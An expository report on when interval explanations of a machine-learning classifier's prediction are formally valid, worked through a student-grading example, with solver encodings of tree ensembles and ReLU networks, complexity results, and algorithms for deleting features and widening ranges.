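# When an interval explanation of a model's prediction is formally valid

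## What it means for an interval explanation to be valid

An interval explanation justifies one prediction of a machine-learning model by giving a range for each input value that matters. For example, a model that grades students might give one of them a B, with the reason "quiz mark between 0 and 6.6, project mark between 7 and 8.8". A reader who accepts this reason will assume that other students with marks in those ranges also get a B. The explanation is valid if the model gives a B to every such student. An explanation that has only been found to hold for most of them, or for all those somebody tried, reads the same but may be false.

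The idea comes from formal explainable AI, a field in which researchers treat a model as a mathematical function and prove statements about its predictions. A classifier is a function that assigns every input one class from a fixed list. An input is a row of values, one per feature (a quiz mark, an age, a number of legs). Each feature has a domain, the set of values it can take. The feature space is the set of all possible rows. The instance is the input whose prediction somebody wants to understand.

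A local explanation concerns one instance rather than the model as a whole. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) describes local explanations in general as a region that contains the instance, paired with a simple classifier that stands in for the model inside that region. For an interval explanation, the region is a box, the set of inputs whose features lie within stated ranges, and the classifier returns the same class everywhere in it. Anchors (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018), a widely used method, produces explanations of this kind from sampled inputs. For a feature without a natural order, such as the colour of a car, a list of allowed values replaces the range.

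### A grading model small enough to check by hand

The student with the B comes from Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2023), in *Delivering Inflated Explanations*. Their model takes four marks, each from 0 to 10: quiz (Q), exam (X), homework (H) and an optional research project (R). It computes a final score

S = max(0.3Q + 0.6X + 0.1H, R)

and gives an A when S is at least 9, a B when S is at least 7 and below 9, and lower grades below that. The instance is (Q, X, H, R) = (5, 10, 5, 8). The weighted coursework comes to 1.5 + 6 + 0.5 = 8, the project mark is also 8, so S = 8 and the grade is B. The explanation is:

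Q in [0, 6.6] and R in [7, 8.8], therefore B.

A few lines of arithmetic show that everyone in the box gets a B. S is the larger of the project and coursework marks, so a project mark of 7 or more keeps S at 7 or more, whatever the other marks are. An A requires the project or the coursework to reach 9. The project mark is at most 8.8. The coursework mark is highest when exam and homework are both perfect, which gives 0.3Q + 7, and at Q = 6.6 that is 8.98. This argument covers the infinitely many combinations of marks in the box without checking any of them individually. For a model with hundreds of trees or thousands of weights, a program called a verifier has to do the equivalent work.

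### The definition

Here κ is the classifier, v is the instance, c is the class, and l and u are the lower and upper ends of a range. An interval explanation of the form "these ranges, therefore c" is valid when three conditions hold.

- **Membership:** v lies in the box.
- **Prediction:** κ(v) = c.
- **Sufficiency:** ∀x ∈ F: [ l_j ≤ x_j ≤ u_j for each listed feature j ] → κ(x) = c, where F is the feature space.

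Sufficiency means that every possible input whose listed features fall within their ranges receives class c. A single such input with a different prediction (a counterexample) makes the explanation invalid. The requirement includes combinations of marks that no student has ever had. Some researchers find this too strict and consider only inputs that can occur. *Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints* (2024) gives an example in which a smaller set of features is then sufficient.

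Without the membership condition, a box could be sufficient without containing the instance it is meant to explain. No mark satisfies the range "Q between 8 and 3", for example, so the box is empty, no counterexample can exist, and sufficiency holds trivially for any class. *Leveraging Argumentation for Generating Robust Sample-based Explanations* (Amgoud, Muller and Trenquier, 2023) rules out empty boxes in its own definitions by requiring that at least one known instance match the rule. A non-empty box can also fail to contain the instance. "Q in [0, 6.6] and R in [7, 7.5], therefore B" is true of the grading model, but it cannot explain the grade of a student whose project mark was 8.

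The prediction condition is logically redundant, since if v is in the box and everything in the box gets class c, then v gets class c. Stating it separately makes clear that c is the model's actual output for this student, not the grade a teacher would have given. Sufficiency is the main restriction. Without it, any box containing the student would be valid, even the whole feature space, where the model predicts every grade from A to F.

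Features that the explanation leaves out may take any value in their domain. The formula of Izza and colleagues restricts only the listed features, while x runs over the entire feature space. If the unlisted features were instead fixed at this student's values, "R in [0, 8.8], therefore B" would count as an explanation. With quiz, exam and homework held at 5, 10 and 5, the coursework stays at 8, and any project mark R in that range leaves the grade unchanged. But the explanation is not valid when the other three marks can vary, because a student with zeros throughout gets an F.

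Under this definition, two valid explanations for different classes cannot overlap, because the model would have to predict both classes for any input in both boxes. Amgoud and colleagues give an example of overlapping explanations from a loan model. One customer is told "accepted, because age is at most 45" and another is told "rejected, because salary is at most 50K". A 30-year-old who earns 40K fits both reasons, so at least one explanation is invalid, and we can tell this without running the model again.

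### Abductive and inflated abductive explanations

Formal work on explanations started with single values and came to ranges later. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of features that guarantees the prediction when those features keep the instance's values:

∀x ∈ F: [ x_j = v_j for each j in the set ] → κ(x) = c

A set is minimal if removing any feature from it breaks the guarantee. For the student with the B, the set is {quiz, project}, and the rule becomes "Q = 5 and R = 8, therefore B". With those two marks fixed, the coursework reaches at most 8.5, and the project mark keeps S at 8 or above. Examining the features in another order would not change this student's abductive explanation, although Izza and colleagues remark that it would. If the quiz mark is free, the coursework can reach 9.5 even with exam and homework fixed at 10 and 5. If the project mark is free, a project mark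 of 10 is enough for an A. Every abductive explanation of this grade must therefore contain both features, and since the two together are sufficient, {quiz, project} is the only one.

The explanation "Q = 5 and R = 8" applies to hardly anyone. An inflated abductive explanation keeps the same features but replaces each value with a set containing it, widened until no other value can be added without losing the guarantee. Here, this gives the ranges [0, 6.6] and [7, 8.8]. These are maximal only for a search that moves in steps of 0.2; the exact upper limits are a quiz mark just below 6⅔ and a project mark just below 9. Izza and colleagues give an example with categories, in which a model of accident risk flags a young adult with a red car, and the explanation widens to "young adult or senior, with a car that is red, blue, green or black". When all features are numerical, the result is usually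 a lower and an upper bound per feature, the form used in *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization* (2026).

A valid explanation need not have a minimal set of features or maximal ranges. "Q in [4, 6], R in [7.5, 8.5] and H in [2, 9], therefore B" is valid, even though the homework condition could be dropped and the other two ranges could be wider.

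Abductive explanations have several names in the literature. Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018) introduced them in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* as prime implicant explanations, or PI-explanations. These are sets of features that, once fixed, keep the decision the same however the other features change. In logic, an implicant is a combination of conditions that makes a formula true, and it is prime if removing any condition would stop it from being an implicant. Darwiche and Hirth (2020) renamed these explanations sufficient reasons in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*. A "weak" abductive explanation, a term used in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026), may contain superfluous features, but its guarantee is as strong as that of any other abductive explanation.

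The terms for valid and invalid explanations also vary. In *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019) call an explanation optimistic if it is invalid, meaning that some input fits it but gets a different prediction. They call it pessimistic if it contains unnecessary conditions. They also use "global" for an explanation that holds over the whole feature space, even though it explains just one instance. Amgoud and colleagues use "correct" and "incorrect" for what this report calls valid and invalid. "Robust" has the least settled meaning. It often means the same guarantee, limited to inputs close to the instance, but Amgoud and colleagues use it in the title of a paper about explanations built from samples.

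### Precision and coverage

Precision puts a number on how nearly an explanation is valid. It is the share of inputs in the box that receive the instance's prediction, given some distribution μ from which inputs come. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) has the formula, which in the notation used here is

precision(B) = Pr over x ~ μ of [ κ(x) = κ(v), given that x is in the box B ]

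Dropping the quiz from the running example gives the explanation "R in [7, 8.8], therefore B". This rule fails only when the coursework reaches 9, which takes near-perfect marks almost everywhere. If all marks are independent and uniform between 0 and 10, this happens for exactly 1 input in 108, so the precision is 107/108, or about 99.1%. A hundred random draws from the box would all be classified as B about 39% of the time. The explanation is still invalid, because a student with marks of 10, 10, 10 and 8 is a counterexample.

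The 99.1% precision depends on the uniform distribution as well as the rule. In a class where every student has at least 9 in quiz, exam and homework, the coursework is always at least 9, everybody gets an A, and the same rule for the same model has zero precision. Validity depends only on which inputs are considered, not on their distribution.

A valid explanation has precision 1 under any distribution that gives its box positive probability. Conversely, precision 1 guarantees validity when there are finitely many inputs and each has positive probability, but not always when features are continuous. For example, extending the valid explanation to "Q in [0, 6.6] and R in [7, 9]" makes it invalid, because a project mark of exactly 9 gives an A. Its precision is still 1 under uniform marks, because that exact mark has probability zero. This distinction matters when a paper such as *Interpretable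 Regional Descriptors* (2023) uses precision 1 as its criterion for a box, since a test on randomly drawn inputs would practically never include a mark of exactly 9.

If a box is valid, every smaller box inside it that contains the instance is also valid, but shrinking a box can lower its precision. For example, adding the condition "exam mark between 9 and 10" to the rule about the project lowers precision from 99.1% to 91.3%, because it concentrates the box on strong students, who are the ones who might get an A.

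Coverage is the share of the feature space, or of a dataset, that lies in the box. If marks are uniformly distributed, the rule about the project alone covers 18% of inputs, and the valid explanation that includes the quiz covers 11.9%. The abductive explanation "Q = 5 and R = 8" covers 0%, because it allows only one exact value for each mark. If marks were whole numbers, it would cover 1 of the 121 possible pairs of quiz and project marks, and the widened version would cover 14.

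A valid interval explanation is informative when its box is large enough to contain cases that somebody cares about. If every feature is fixed at the instance's own value, the box shrinks to a single point and the explanation is trivially valid. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg note that any one-point region has a perfect score but conveys nothing beyond the model's output. At the other extreme, an explanation covering the whole feature space would have to replace the model altogether. The two authors don't name an ideal size and treat coverage (their term is local mass) as a property to report, which seems right.

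### Right, short or convincing

An explanation can be valid even when the prediction is wrong. Suppose the university meant to give this student an A, but the grading formula contains a mistake. The ranges for quiz and project still guarantee a B from the model as it stands, and anyone looking for the mistake would want to know that. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, make the same distinction for language models and insist that incorrect predictions should be as open to interpretation as correct ones. A valid reason also doesn't have to be a good one. Darwiche and Hirth describe a college admission classifier that accepts an applicant called Susan. One sufficient reason for the decision is that she passed the entrance exam and comes from a rich hometown, and because this reason is valid, it exposes the classifier's bias.

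Validity is also separate from length, and shortening an explanation often works against validity, because leaving out a condition enlarges the box and lets in counterexamples. Ignatiev and colleagues trained a small tree-based model on a well-known dataset of animals and looked at its prediction that the pit viper is a reptile. Anchors explained the prediction with four conditions: no hair, no milk, no teeth and no fins. The toad, as recorded in the dataset, meets all four, but the model classifies it as an amphibian, so the rule is false. An explanation with a guarantee had six conditions: no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail.

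An explanation can also sound right and be invalid. In the grading example, the exam carries 60% of the coursework mark, and the student scored 10 on it. Most people would expect the exam to be part of the reason for the grade and would accept "exam between 9 and 10, project between 7 and 8.8, therefore B". That explanation is invalid, and its precision is only 91.3%. The valid explanation leaves out the exam and includes a mediocre quiz mark, because the project mark alone rules out a C and the weak quiz mark rules out an A, even if the rest of the coursework is perfect.

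### Two senses of "plausible"

Researchers call both these doubtful kinds of explanation plausible, but they mean different things by the word. *Non-Monotonic Explanation Functions* (Amgoud, 2021) calls an explanation absolute when it comes from the whole feature space and plausible when it comes from only part of it, as with Anchors and the related method LIME. Amgoud and colleagues formalize this by replacing "every input in the feature space" with "every input in the sample" in the definition of an abductive explanation. One of their examples has four yes/no features and a sample of seven inputs. Only one input in the sample has 0 for both its third and fourth features, and it belongs to class c0, so those two values count as a plausible explanation of c0. An eighth input, outside the sample, has the same two values but belongs to class c1.

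A new input can overturn an explanation that is plausible in this sense, whereas a valid explanation stays valid as long as the model doesn't change. *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers* (2024) reports an argument in defence of plausible explanations, which is that models themselves come from datasets and not from a complete search of the feature space, so explanations drawn from a dataset are consistent with the rest of machine learning. The same passage also refers to explanations "valid on a subset of feature space", so a reader has to check which inputs an author means when calling an explanation valid.

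The other sense is psychological. Jacovi and Goldberg use "plausibility" to mean how convincing an interpretation is to people, and distinguish it from faithfulness, which is how accurately the interpretation reflects what the model does. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that an interpretation can be plausible in this sense whether or not the model was correct. Researchers measure plausibility by comparing the words an explanation highlights with the words human annotators picked, or by asking people directly, and neither procedure involves looking for a counterexample.

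In the grading example, one rule is plausible on the evidence of samples and another is plausible to a human reader, but neither is valid. The first rule, "project between 7 and 8.8, therefore B", passes 107 out of 108 random checks, but a reader who knows about the perfect exam may well find it incomplete. Adding the exam makes the rule more persuasive but gives it nearly ten times as many exceptions per student in the box.

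## The case for a guarantee at every input

An explanation of the form "these ranges, therefore B" is a rule, and a single exception makes it false. The formal explainability school starts from this observation. Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018) and Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019) both turn the model into a logical formula and derive explanations from it. Shih's group compiles the model in advance into a form that represents all the prime implicants behind a prediction. Ignatiev and colleagues compute one explanation at a time, on request, and expect this to scale better.

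The case for a guarantee at every input is strongest where people act on explanations. A loan officer who reads "income below 30,000 and two missed payments, therefore refused" may advise the next customer with those figures not to apply. An auditor may conclude from the same explanation that the customer's age made no difference. Both are reasoning about inputs other than the one explained, and they can rely on their conclusions only if the model refuses every applicant who fits the explanation.

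High precision protects these readers less than they might expect, because the exceptions may all fall on one group. The rule "project between 7 and 8.8, therefore B" has a precision of 99.1%, but it is wrong for every student whose coursework mark is 9 or more. A reader who knows only the percentage can't tell which students the rule gets wrong.

Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Explanations for Tree Ensembles*, go further and argue that explanations can build trust only if they are rigorous, meaning that they reflect true properties of the model. The paper's experiments measure solvers, so they don't test this claim about people. The narrower point about new cases holds regardless of what people trust.

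There is also some evidence that sampling gives wrong answers in practice. In *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions*, Lawless, Weng and colleagues (2025) studied linear models and looked for groups of people who cannot obtain the favourable prediction through any change open to them. They call a box confined if this is true of everyone in it. On a dataset about automated Twitter accounts, they tested 100 random points from each of 20 groups, and for 5 groups the sample contained nobody who could change the outcome. An exact method confirmed that one of these five was confined, but the other four contained exceptions that the sample had missed. Errors were much rarer on a credit dataset with 715 groups, where the same sampling wrongly classified 0.8% as confined.

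### A search for one counterexample

The exact check searches the box for a single input that breaks the rule, because the box contains infinitely many inputs and testing them all is impossible. The explanation is valid if no such input exists. The search needs three sets of constraints.

1. The model, as equations and logical conditions that link the input to the output.
2. The box, as bounds for each listed feature and the full domain for every other feature.
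3. The condition that the prediction is not c.

A solver then looks for values that satisfy all the constraints at once. SAT solvers work with variables that are either true or false, and SMT solvers can also handle numbers. Ignatiev and colleagues use an SMT solver called Z3 with linear arithmetic over the rational numbers. This theory is decidable, so the search always ends if given enough time. One call to the solver either finds a solution, whose feature values are a counterexample, or shows that there is none and the explanation is valid.

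For the grading model and the explanation "Q in [0, 6.6] and R in [7, 8.8], therefore B", the constraints are:

- **Model:** C = 0.3Q + 0.6X + 0.1H, S ≥ C, S ≥ R, and (S = C or S = R)
- **Box:** 0 ≤ Q ≤ 6.6, 7 ≤ R ≤ 8.8, 0 ≤ X ≤ 10, 0 ≤ H ≤ 10
- **Not B:** S < 7 or S ≥ 9

C is the coursework mark, R is the project mark, and the conditions on S make S the larger of the two. The solver has to resolve two "or" conditions. S < 7 is impossible because S ≥ R ≥ 7. If S ≥ 9, then S = R or S = C, so one of the two marks must be at least 9, but inside the box R is at most 8.8 and C is at most 8.98. Every branch ends in a contradiction, so the explanation is valid.

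If we drop the quiz range, the last branch has a solution, for example Q = X = H = 10 and R = 7, which gives S = 10 and an A. The solver returns this student as a counterexample. Ignatiev and colleagues note that the solver can also list more counterexamples, which show when and why the explanation fails. They used the check to audit explanations from Anchors and LIME, and most of those explanations failed on four of the five datasets.

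The check requires access to the model's internals, because someone who can only send inputs and read predictions can't write down the first set of constraints. For one family of models, though, predictions alone are enough.

### Two corners of a monotone model

A classifier is monotone if raising a feature never lowers the predicted class. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) defines this formally for ordered classes, such as grades from F up to A. If a ≤ b, meaning that no feature of a exceeds the same feature of b, then κ(a) ≤ κ(b). The grading model is monotone because every mark has a positive weight in the score and taking the larger of two marks preserves the order.

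For such a model, checking two inputs is enough to tell whether a box is valid. The lower corner l has every feature at the lowest value in its range, or in its domain if the explanation doesn't list that feature. The upper corner u has every feature at the highest value. Any input x in the box satisfies l ≤ x ≤ u, so κ(l) ≤ κ(x) ≤ κ(u). If both corners receive class c, so must x. If either corner receives a different class, that corner is a counterexample, since it belongs to the box.

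In the running example, the lower corner is (0, 0, 0, 7). The coursework mark is 0 and the project mark is 7, so S = 7, just enough for a B. The upper corner is (6.6, 10, 10, 8.8), where S = 8.98, also a B. These two calculations prove the explanation valid. Without the quiz range, the upper corner becomes (10, 10, 10, 8.8) and gets an A.

Izza and colleagues print the quiz range as [3.4, 6.6] at one point in their 2023 paper. With the project range unchanged, checking the corners shows that this range is valid but narrower than necessary, because a student with a quiz mark of 0 still gets a B.

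*Explanations for Monotonic Classifiers* (2021) treats the classifier as a black box and uses only its predictions at chosen points. The user must already know that the model is monotone, since no finite number of predictions can establish this for continuous features. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* calls monotonicity the most important assumption behind the computability of logic-based explanations. That seems too strong, because solvers also compute explanations for tree ensembles, which are often not monotone, though this takes more computation.

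### Certificates for linear models

A linear classifier computes a weighted sum of the features and compares it with a threshold. Each feature contributes independently, so the worst input in a box is easy to find. For a prediction above the threshold, this input has every feature with a positive weight at the bottom of its range and every feature with a negative weight at the top. If the prediction is the same at this input, the box is valid. *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (2026) covers linear models that can also decline to classify an input, and computes the per-feature quantities for its explanations in time proportional to the number of features.

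This shortcut can fail when features constrain one another. If years of account history can't exceed age, the worst value of one feature may be impossible in combination with the worst value of the other. The check then becomes a system of linear inequalities, and a classical result called Farkas' lemma guarantees a short proof whenever such a system has no solution. For a system Ax ≤ b, exactly one of the following is true:

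- There is an x with Ax ≤ b.
- There is a y ≥ 0 with Aᵀy = 0 and bᵀy = −1.

The entries of y are multipliers, one for each inequality. If we multiply each inequality by its entry and add the results, the variables cancel, leaving 0 ≤ −1. Since this is false, the inequalities can't all hold, and y is a certificate of that.

The last branch of the grading check is a system of this kind:

Q ≤ 6.6, X ≤ 10, H ≤ 10, −0.3Q − 0.6X − 0.1H ≤ −9

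The fourth inequality requires the coursework to reach 9. Multiplying the four inequalities by 15, 30, 5 and 50 and adding them gives 0 on the left and 99 + 300 + 50 − 450 = −1 on the right. Since 0 ≤ −1 is false, nobody in the box reaches 9 in coursework. A reader can check this with a calculator, without trusting the solver that found the multipliers.

Lawless and colleagues search for certificates like this to prove that a box is confined. The unknowns in their system are a person in the box and a change that person could make, and the person must receive the favourable prediction after the change. If the system has no solution, nobody in the box can obtain that prediction. Farkas' lemma covers only continuous variables, so discrete features need a separate certificate for each combination of their values. One of the credit datasets has more than 2⁴² combinations. They prove that for many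 common constraints the solver can treat discrete features as continuous, which reduces the number for that dataset to four.

When people can change some of their features, a confined box guarantees more than a valid explanation does, because the refusal must hold after every change they can make. The two guarantees coincide in Lawless and colleagues' audit of Pennsylvania's sentencing risk instrument, a public scoring formula with 37 features that rates an offender as low-risk below 5 points. The audit kept age and gender fixed and let everything else vary, including criminal history, as long as the features stayed consistent with each other. A confined box is therefore a valid interval explanation that lists only age and gender. The search found two such boxes. The paper gives "Age 21-25 and Male" as an example of the rules it produces, which means that no man of that age can get a low-risk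 rating, whatever his record. The audit needed the formula but no data about offenders.

### Encoding a tree ensemble

A decision tree sends an input through a series of tests until it reaches a leaf, and a tree ensemble combines many trees. In the boosted trees that Ignatiev and colleagues study, each tree belongs to one class and each leaf holds a number. The model adds up the numbers for each class and predicts the class with the highest total. The small classifier that labels the pit viper a reptile has one tree per class, and each tree has a single test:

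| Class | Test | Score if yes | Score if no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amphibian | tail | −0.0547 | 0.0079 |
| Bird | feathers | 0.2853 | −0.0547 |
| Bug | six legs | 0.1842 | −0.0552 |
| Fish | fins | 0.1946 | −0.0549 |
| Invertebrate | backbone | −0.0550 | 0.1088 |
| Mammal | milk | 0.3615 | −0.0537 |
| Reptile | venomous | 0.0290 | −0.0445 |

The encoding has a true-or-false variable for each test, a number r for each tree's score, and a number v for each class's total. Every path through a tree becomes an implication. The first tree gives "tail → r₁ = −0.0547" and "no tail → r₁ = 0.0079". Each class's total is the sum of its trees' scores, which here is just v₁ = r₁. The condition "not a reptile" becomes "at least one of v₁ to v₆ is as large as v₇".

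The Anchors explanation of the pit viper has four conditions, but the model tests only two of them, no milk and no fins. The solver can therefore choose the answers to the model's other five tests. An animal with a backbone but no tail, feathers, six legs or venom, such as the toad, scores 0.0079 as an amphibian and −0.0445 as a reptile. The six-condition explanation with a guarantee fixes the answer to every test except venom to match the pit viper's. The six other classes then score between −0.0552 and −0.0537, while reptile scores at least −0.0445, so the constraints have no solution and the explanation is valid.

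Numerical features must also be divided into intervals. For example, a boosted-tree model for the Iris dataset classifies flowers into three species by their measurements, and it compares petal length with 2.45, 3, 4.75 and 4.85. These thresholds create five intervals. If the other features stay fixed, changing the petal length within an interval doesn't change the output, so the encoding doesn't need the exact length. It has a variable for each threshold and adds conditions such as "below 2.45 implies below 3". Without them, the solver could return a petal length that is both below 2.45 and above 4.85.

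Comparing sums of scores takes a lot of computation for solvers that work only with true-or-false variables. *Using MaxSAT for Efficient Explanations of Tree Ensembles* (Ignatiev, Izza and colleagues, 2022) replaces the comparison with an optimisation problem. A MaxSAT solver looks for the assignment with the greatest total weight. For each rival class, it maximises the rival's total score minus the predicted class's over all inputs that fit the explanation. If every maximum is negative, the model predicts the same class for all of these inputs.

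The paper's example is a flower with a petal length of 1.4, which the model classifies as setosa. With that length fixed, setosa scores 0.72284, versicolor scores at most 0.64125, and virginica stays at −0.41645. Subtracting setosa's score from the other two gives maxima of −0.08159 and −1.13929. Every petal length below 2.45 falls in the same interval as 1.4, so these numbers also prove the rule "petal length below 2.45, therefore setosa". Only the sign of each maximum matters, so the solver can often stop early. Negative maxima establish only that the features are sufficient, although the paper presents them as the test for an abductive explanation. To show that the set of features is also minimal, the solver has to repeat the check with features removed.

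Izza and colleagues (2026) extend this approach to a single encoding for three kinds of tree ensemble. Every leaf has a class and a weight, and the prediction is the class with the greatest total weight. Boosted trees already have this form. In a random forest with majority voting, each tree votes for one class, so every leaf gets weight 1. In a random forest with weighted voting, each leaf holds a probability for every class, so the encoding makes one copy of each tree per class and uses that class's probabilities as weights.

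The researchers tested their encodings on 31 public datasets. Their separate encoding for majority voting needs only a SAT solver. For a forest of 100 trees trained on thyroid data with 21 features, this encoding has 17,854 variables and 29,230 clauses. Finding an abductive explanation, which involves repeated validity checks, took about 0.13 seconds on a laptop.

A proof is only as reliable as the software that produces it. Izza and colleagues left the PyXAI toolkit out of their comparison because an earlier study had found that it can return incorrect or redundant explanations for tree ensembles. Rounding can also cause errors, because the solver may use exact arithmetic while the deployed model rounds. A proof that holds by a margin as small as the rounding error may therefore not hold for the deployed model.

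### Encoding a neural network

Many neural networks consist of rectified linear units, or ReLU units. Each unit computes a weighted sum z of its inputs, usually plus a constant, and outputs y = max(0, z). As constraints, this is

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, and (y = 0 or y = z).

If the box keeps z between a negative number L and a positive number U, a variable a that is either 0 or 1 can replace the "or":

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ U·a, y ≤ z − L·(1 − a)

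The constraints force y = z when a = 1 (the unit is on) and y = 0 when a = 0 (the unit is off). A network's encoding has one such group of constraints per unit, and the outputs of each layer are the inputs of the next. "Not c" is again a comparison between class scores.

The score in the grading model is a network with one ReLU unit, because max(C, R) = R + max(0, C − R). Inside the valid box, z = C − R lies between −8.8 and 1.98, so the unit can be off or on, and the solver has to check both states. When the unit is off, S equals the project mark, which is between 7 and 8.8. When it is on, S equals the coursework mark, which is then at least as high as the project mark and at most 8.98. The problem is linear in each state, so Farkas' lemma applies.

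A network with n units has up to 2ⁿ combinations of states. Bounds on z can rule many of them out. For example, if the box requires a quiz mark of at most 6.6 and a project mark of at least 9, z is always negative and the solver can fix the unit as off. Incomplete verifiers save more time by approximating the units, but they sometimes return "unknown". Trees have been easier so far. Ignatiev and colleagues found their 2019 encoding of boosted trees far more efficient than their earlier encoding of neural networks.

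### How hard the question is

The worst-case difficulty of the check depends on the type of model. The check is easy for a single decision tree because the tests on the path to each leaf define a box, which we can compare with the explanation's box. If the explanation's box overlaps the box of a leaf that predicts a different class, any input in the overlap is a counterexample. Checking every leaf this way takes time proportional to the size of the tree.

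Deciding whether an interval explanation is valid is coNP-complete for tree ensembles. A problem is in coNP if every "no" answer has evidence that is quick to check. Here the evidence is a counterexample, which anyone can check by running it through the model. Nobody knows of a kind of proof for "yes" answers that is always short, and most researchers believe none exists.

The published result, by Izza and colleagues, is about a slightly different problem, deciding whether a set of features is an abductive explanation. They prove that this problem is Dᴾ-complete for random forests with majority voting, and they extend the result to weighted voting and boosted trees. A Dᴾ problem combines a coNP question with an NP question, one whose "yes" answers are quick to check. Here the coNP question is whether the features guarantee the prediction, and the NP question is whether removing any one of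 them breaks the guarantee.

Their proof also shows how hard it is to check validity alone. It starts from a formula with n terms joined by "or", where each term is a list of conditions joined by "and". The forest has one tree per term, which votes 1 if the term is true and 0 otherwise, and n − 1 further trees that always vote 1. Class 1 then wins the majority of the 2n − 1 votes exactly when at least one term is true. The forest therefore predicts 1 on the whole feature space exactly when the formula is always true, and deciding whether a formula of this kind is always true is a standard coNP-complete problem. Checking validity on boxes is also coNP-complete, since the whole feature space is a box and a counterexample is still quick to check.

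A similar construction works for ReLU networks. With yes/no features, a term with k conditions needs one unit, which computes max(0, m − k + 1), where m is the number of conditions that hold. The unit outputs 1 if the term is true and 0 otherwise, so the units' outputs sum to at least 1 exactly when the formula is true. A few extra units that penalise fractional inputs extend the proof to continuous features.

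| Model | Problem | Worst-case difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Is this box valid? | Polynomial, one comparison per leaf |
| Monotone model | Is this box valid? | Two predictions |
| Linear model with independent features | Is this box valid? | One pass over the features |
| Linear model or naive Bayes classifier | Find one abductive explanation | Polynomial |
| Random forest or boosted trees | Is this box valid? | coNP-complete |
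| Random forest or boosted trees | Is this set of features an abductive explanation? | Dᴾ-complete |
| ReLU network | Is this box valid? | coNP-complete |

Izza and colleagues cite earlier work for the polynomial result on linear models and on naive Bayes classifiers, which combine a separate probability for each feature. Finding the shortest abductive explanation of a tree ensemble is harder still. Ignatiev and colleagues note that their method for this may need exponentially many calls to the solver, whereas finding a minimal explanation, which may not be the shortest, takes at most one call per feature.

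These classifications describe the worst case and are a poor guide to running times on a particular model. The thyroid forest belongs to a coNP-complete family, yet the solver explains its predictions in a fraction of a second. Izza and colleagues attribute the manageable size of their encodings to shallow trees, which are 3 to 6 levels deep in their experiments.

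## How valid intervals are built and widened

The exact check determines whether a given box is valid, but a method must first propose the box. Most methods start with the instance itself, a box that fixes every feature and is valid by definition. They then enlarge the box for as long as it passes the check, usually in two stages. Deletion removes features from the explanation, and inflation then widens the intervals of those that remain.

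### Deletion

The deletion algorithm goes through the features in some order. For each one, it runs the check with that feature free to take any value in its domain. If the check passes, the feature stays free. If it fails, the feature returns to the instance's value. For the student with a B and marks of (5, 10, 5, 8), the steps are:

1. **Quiz:** a quiz mark of 10 would raise the coursework to 3 + 6 + 0.5 = 9.5, an A. The quiz goes back to 5.
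2. **Exam:** the coursework is at most 8, and the project keeps S at 8. The exam stays free.
3. **Homework:** with the exam also free, the coursework is at most 8.5. The homework stays free.
4. **Project:** a project mark of 10 gives an A. The project goes back to 8.

This leaves the abductive explanation "Q = 5 and R = 8". One pass is enough because a feature that fails the check would fail it again later, since later boxes contain all the inputs of the earlier ones, including the counterexample.

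Every order gives the same result for this student, but the order matters for a student with 10 in everything and an A. If the project comes last, the algorithm frees the three coursework marks, since a project mark of 10 secures the A, and keeps only the project. If the project comes first, the algorithm frees it, since the coursework mark is also 10, and keeps only the quiz and the exam. Both sets are minimal, but the first is far more useful because "project = 10" widens to "project at least 9", which covers 10% of the feature space. "Quiz = 10 and exam = 10" can't be widened at all. If homework and project are both 0, marks of 10 on the quiz and the exam give a coursework mark of exactly 9, so a lower mark on either one would lose the A.

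We can work out the possible abductive explanations from contrastive explanations. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features that can change the prediction while all other features keep the instance's values. The student with four tens loses the A only if the project mark falls and either the quiz or the exam mark falls too, so the contrastive explanations are {project, quiz} and {project, exam}. Every abductive explanation must contain a feature from each of these sets, because a set left entirely free to vary could change the prediction. The minimal choices are {project} and {quiz, exam}. Izza and colleagues (2023) extend this relationship from single values to ranges.

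### Inflation

The same paper gives the algorithms for widening. They process the remaining features one at a time, keeping each new range in place while widening the next.

For a categorical feature, the algorithm tries every other value in the domain and keeps those that pass the check. For the young adult with the red car in the accident-risk example, this takes seven checks, and the values adult, silver and white fail. Silver fails because some driver who meets the age condition and has a silver car gets the other prediction.

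For an ordered feature, the algorithm first checks whether the range can extend all the way to the end of the domain. If it can't, the algorithm moves the bound outwards in steps of a fixed size δ and stops before the first step that fails. For the student with a B, the ranges approach the exact limits as the steps get smaller:

Q in [0, 6⅔) and R in [7, 9), therefore B.

Kolárik, Fedyukovich and colleagues point out in *Formally Explaining Neural Network Classification* that this search can fail to meet the definition it is meant to satisfy. The definition requires a set of values to which nothing can be added, and such a set may have gaps. A search that moves a bound outwards stops at the first gap and misses any safe values beyond it.

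### Step size

With a large step, the search can overshoot values that would have passed. With a small step, it needs many checks. The results for the grading example, starting from "Q = 5 and R = 8", are:

| Step | Quiz | Project | Checks | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 to 5 | 8 only | 7 | 0% |
| 1 | 0 to 6 | 7 to 8 | 9 | 6% |
| 0.2 | 0 to 6.6 | 7 to 8.8 | 24 | 11.9% |
| 0.01 | 0 to 6.66 | 7 to 8.99 | 372 | 13.3% |

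All four explanations are valid. The step size affects only how much they cover and how long they take to find. Binary search reduces the number of checks needed to locate the limits to within 0.01 from 372 to 31. It tries the midpoint between a bound that passes and one that fails, then repeats this on the half that contains the limit.

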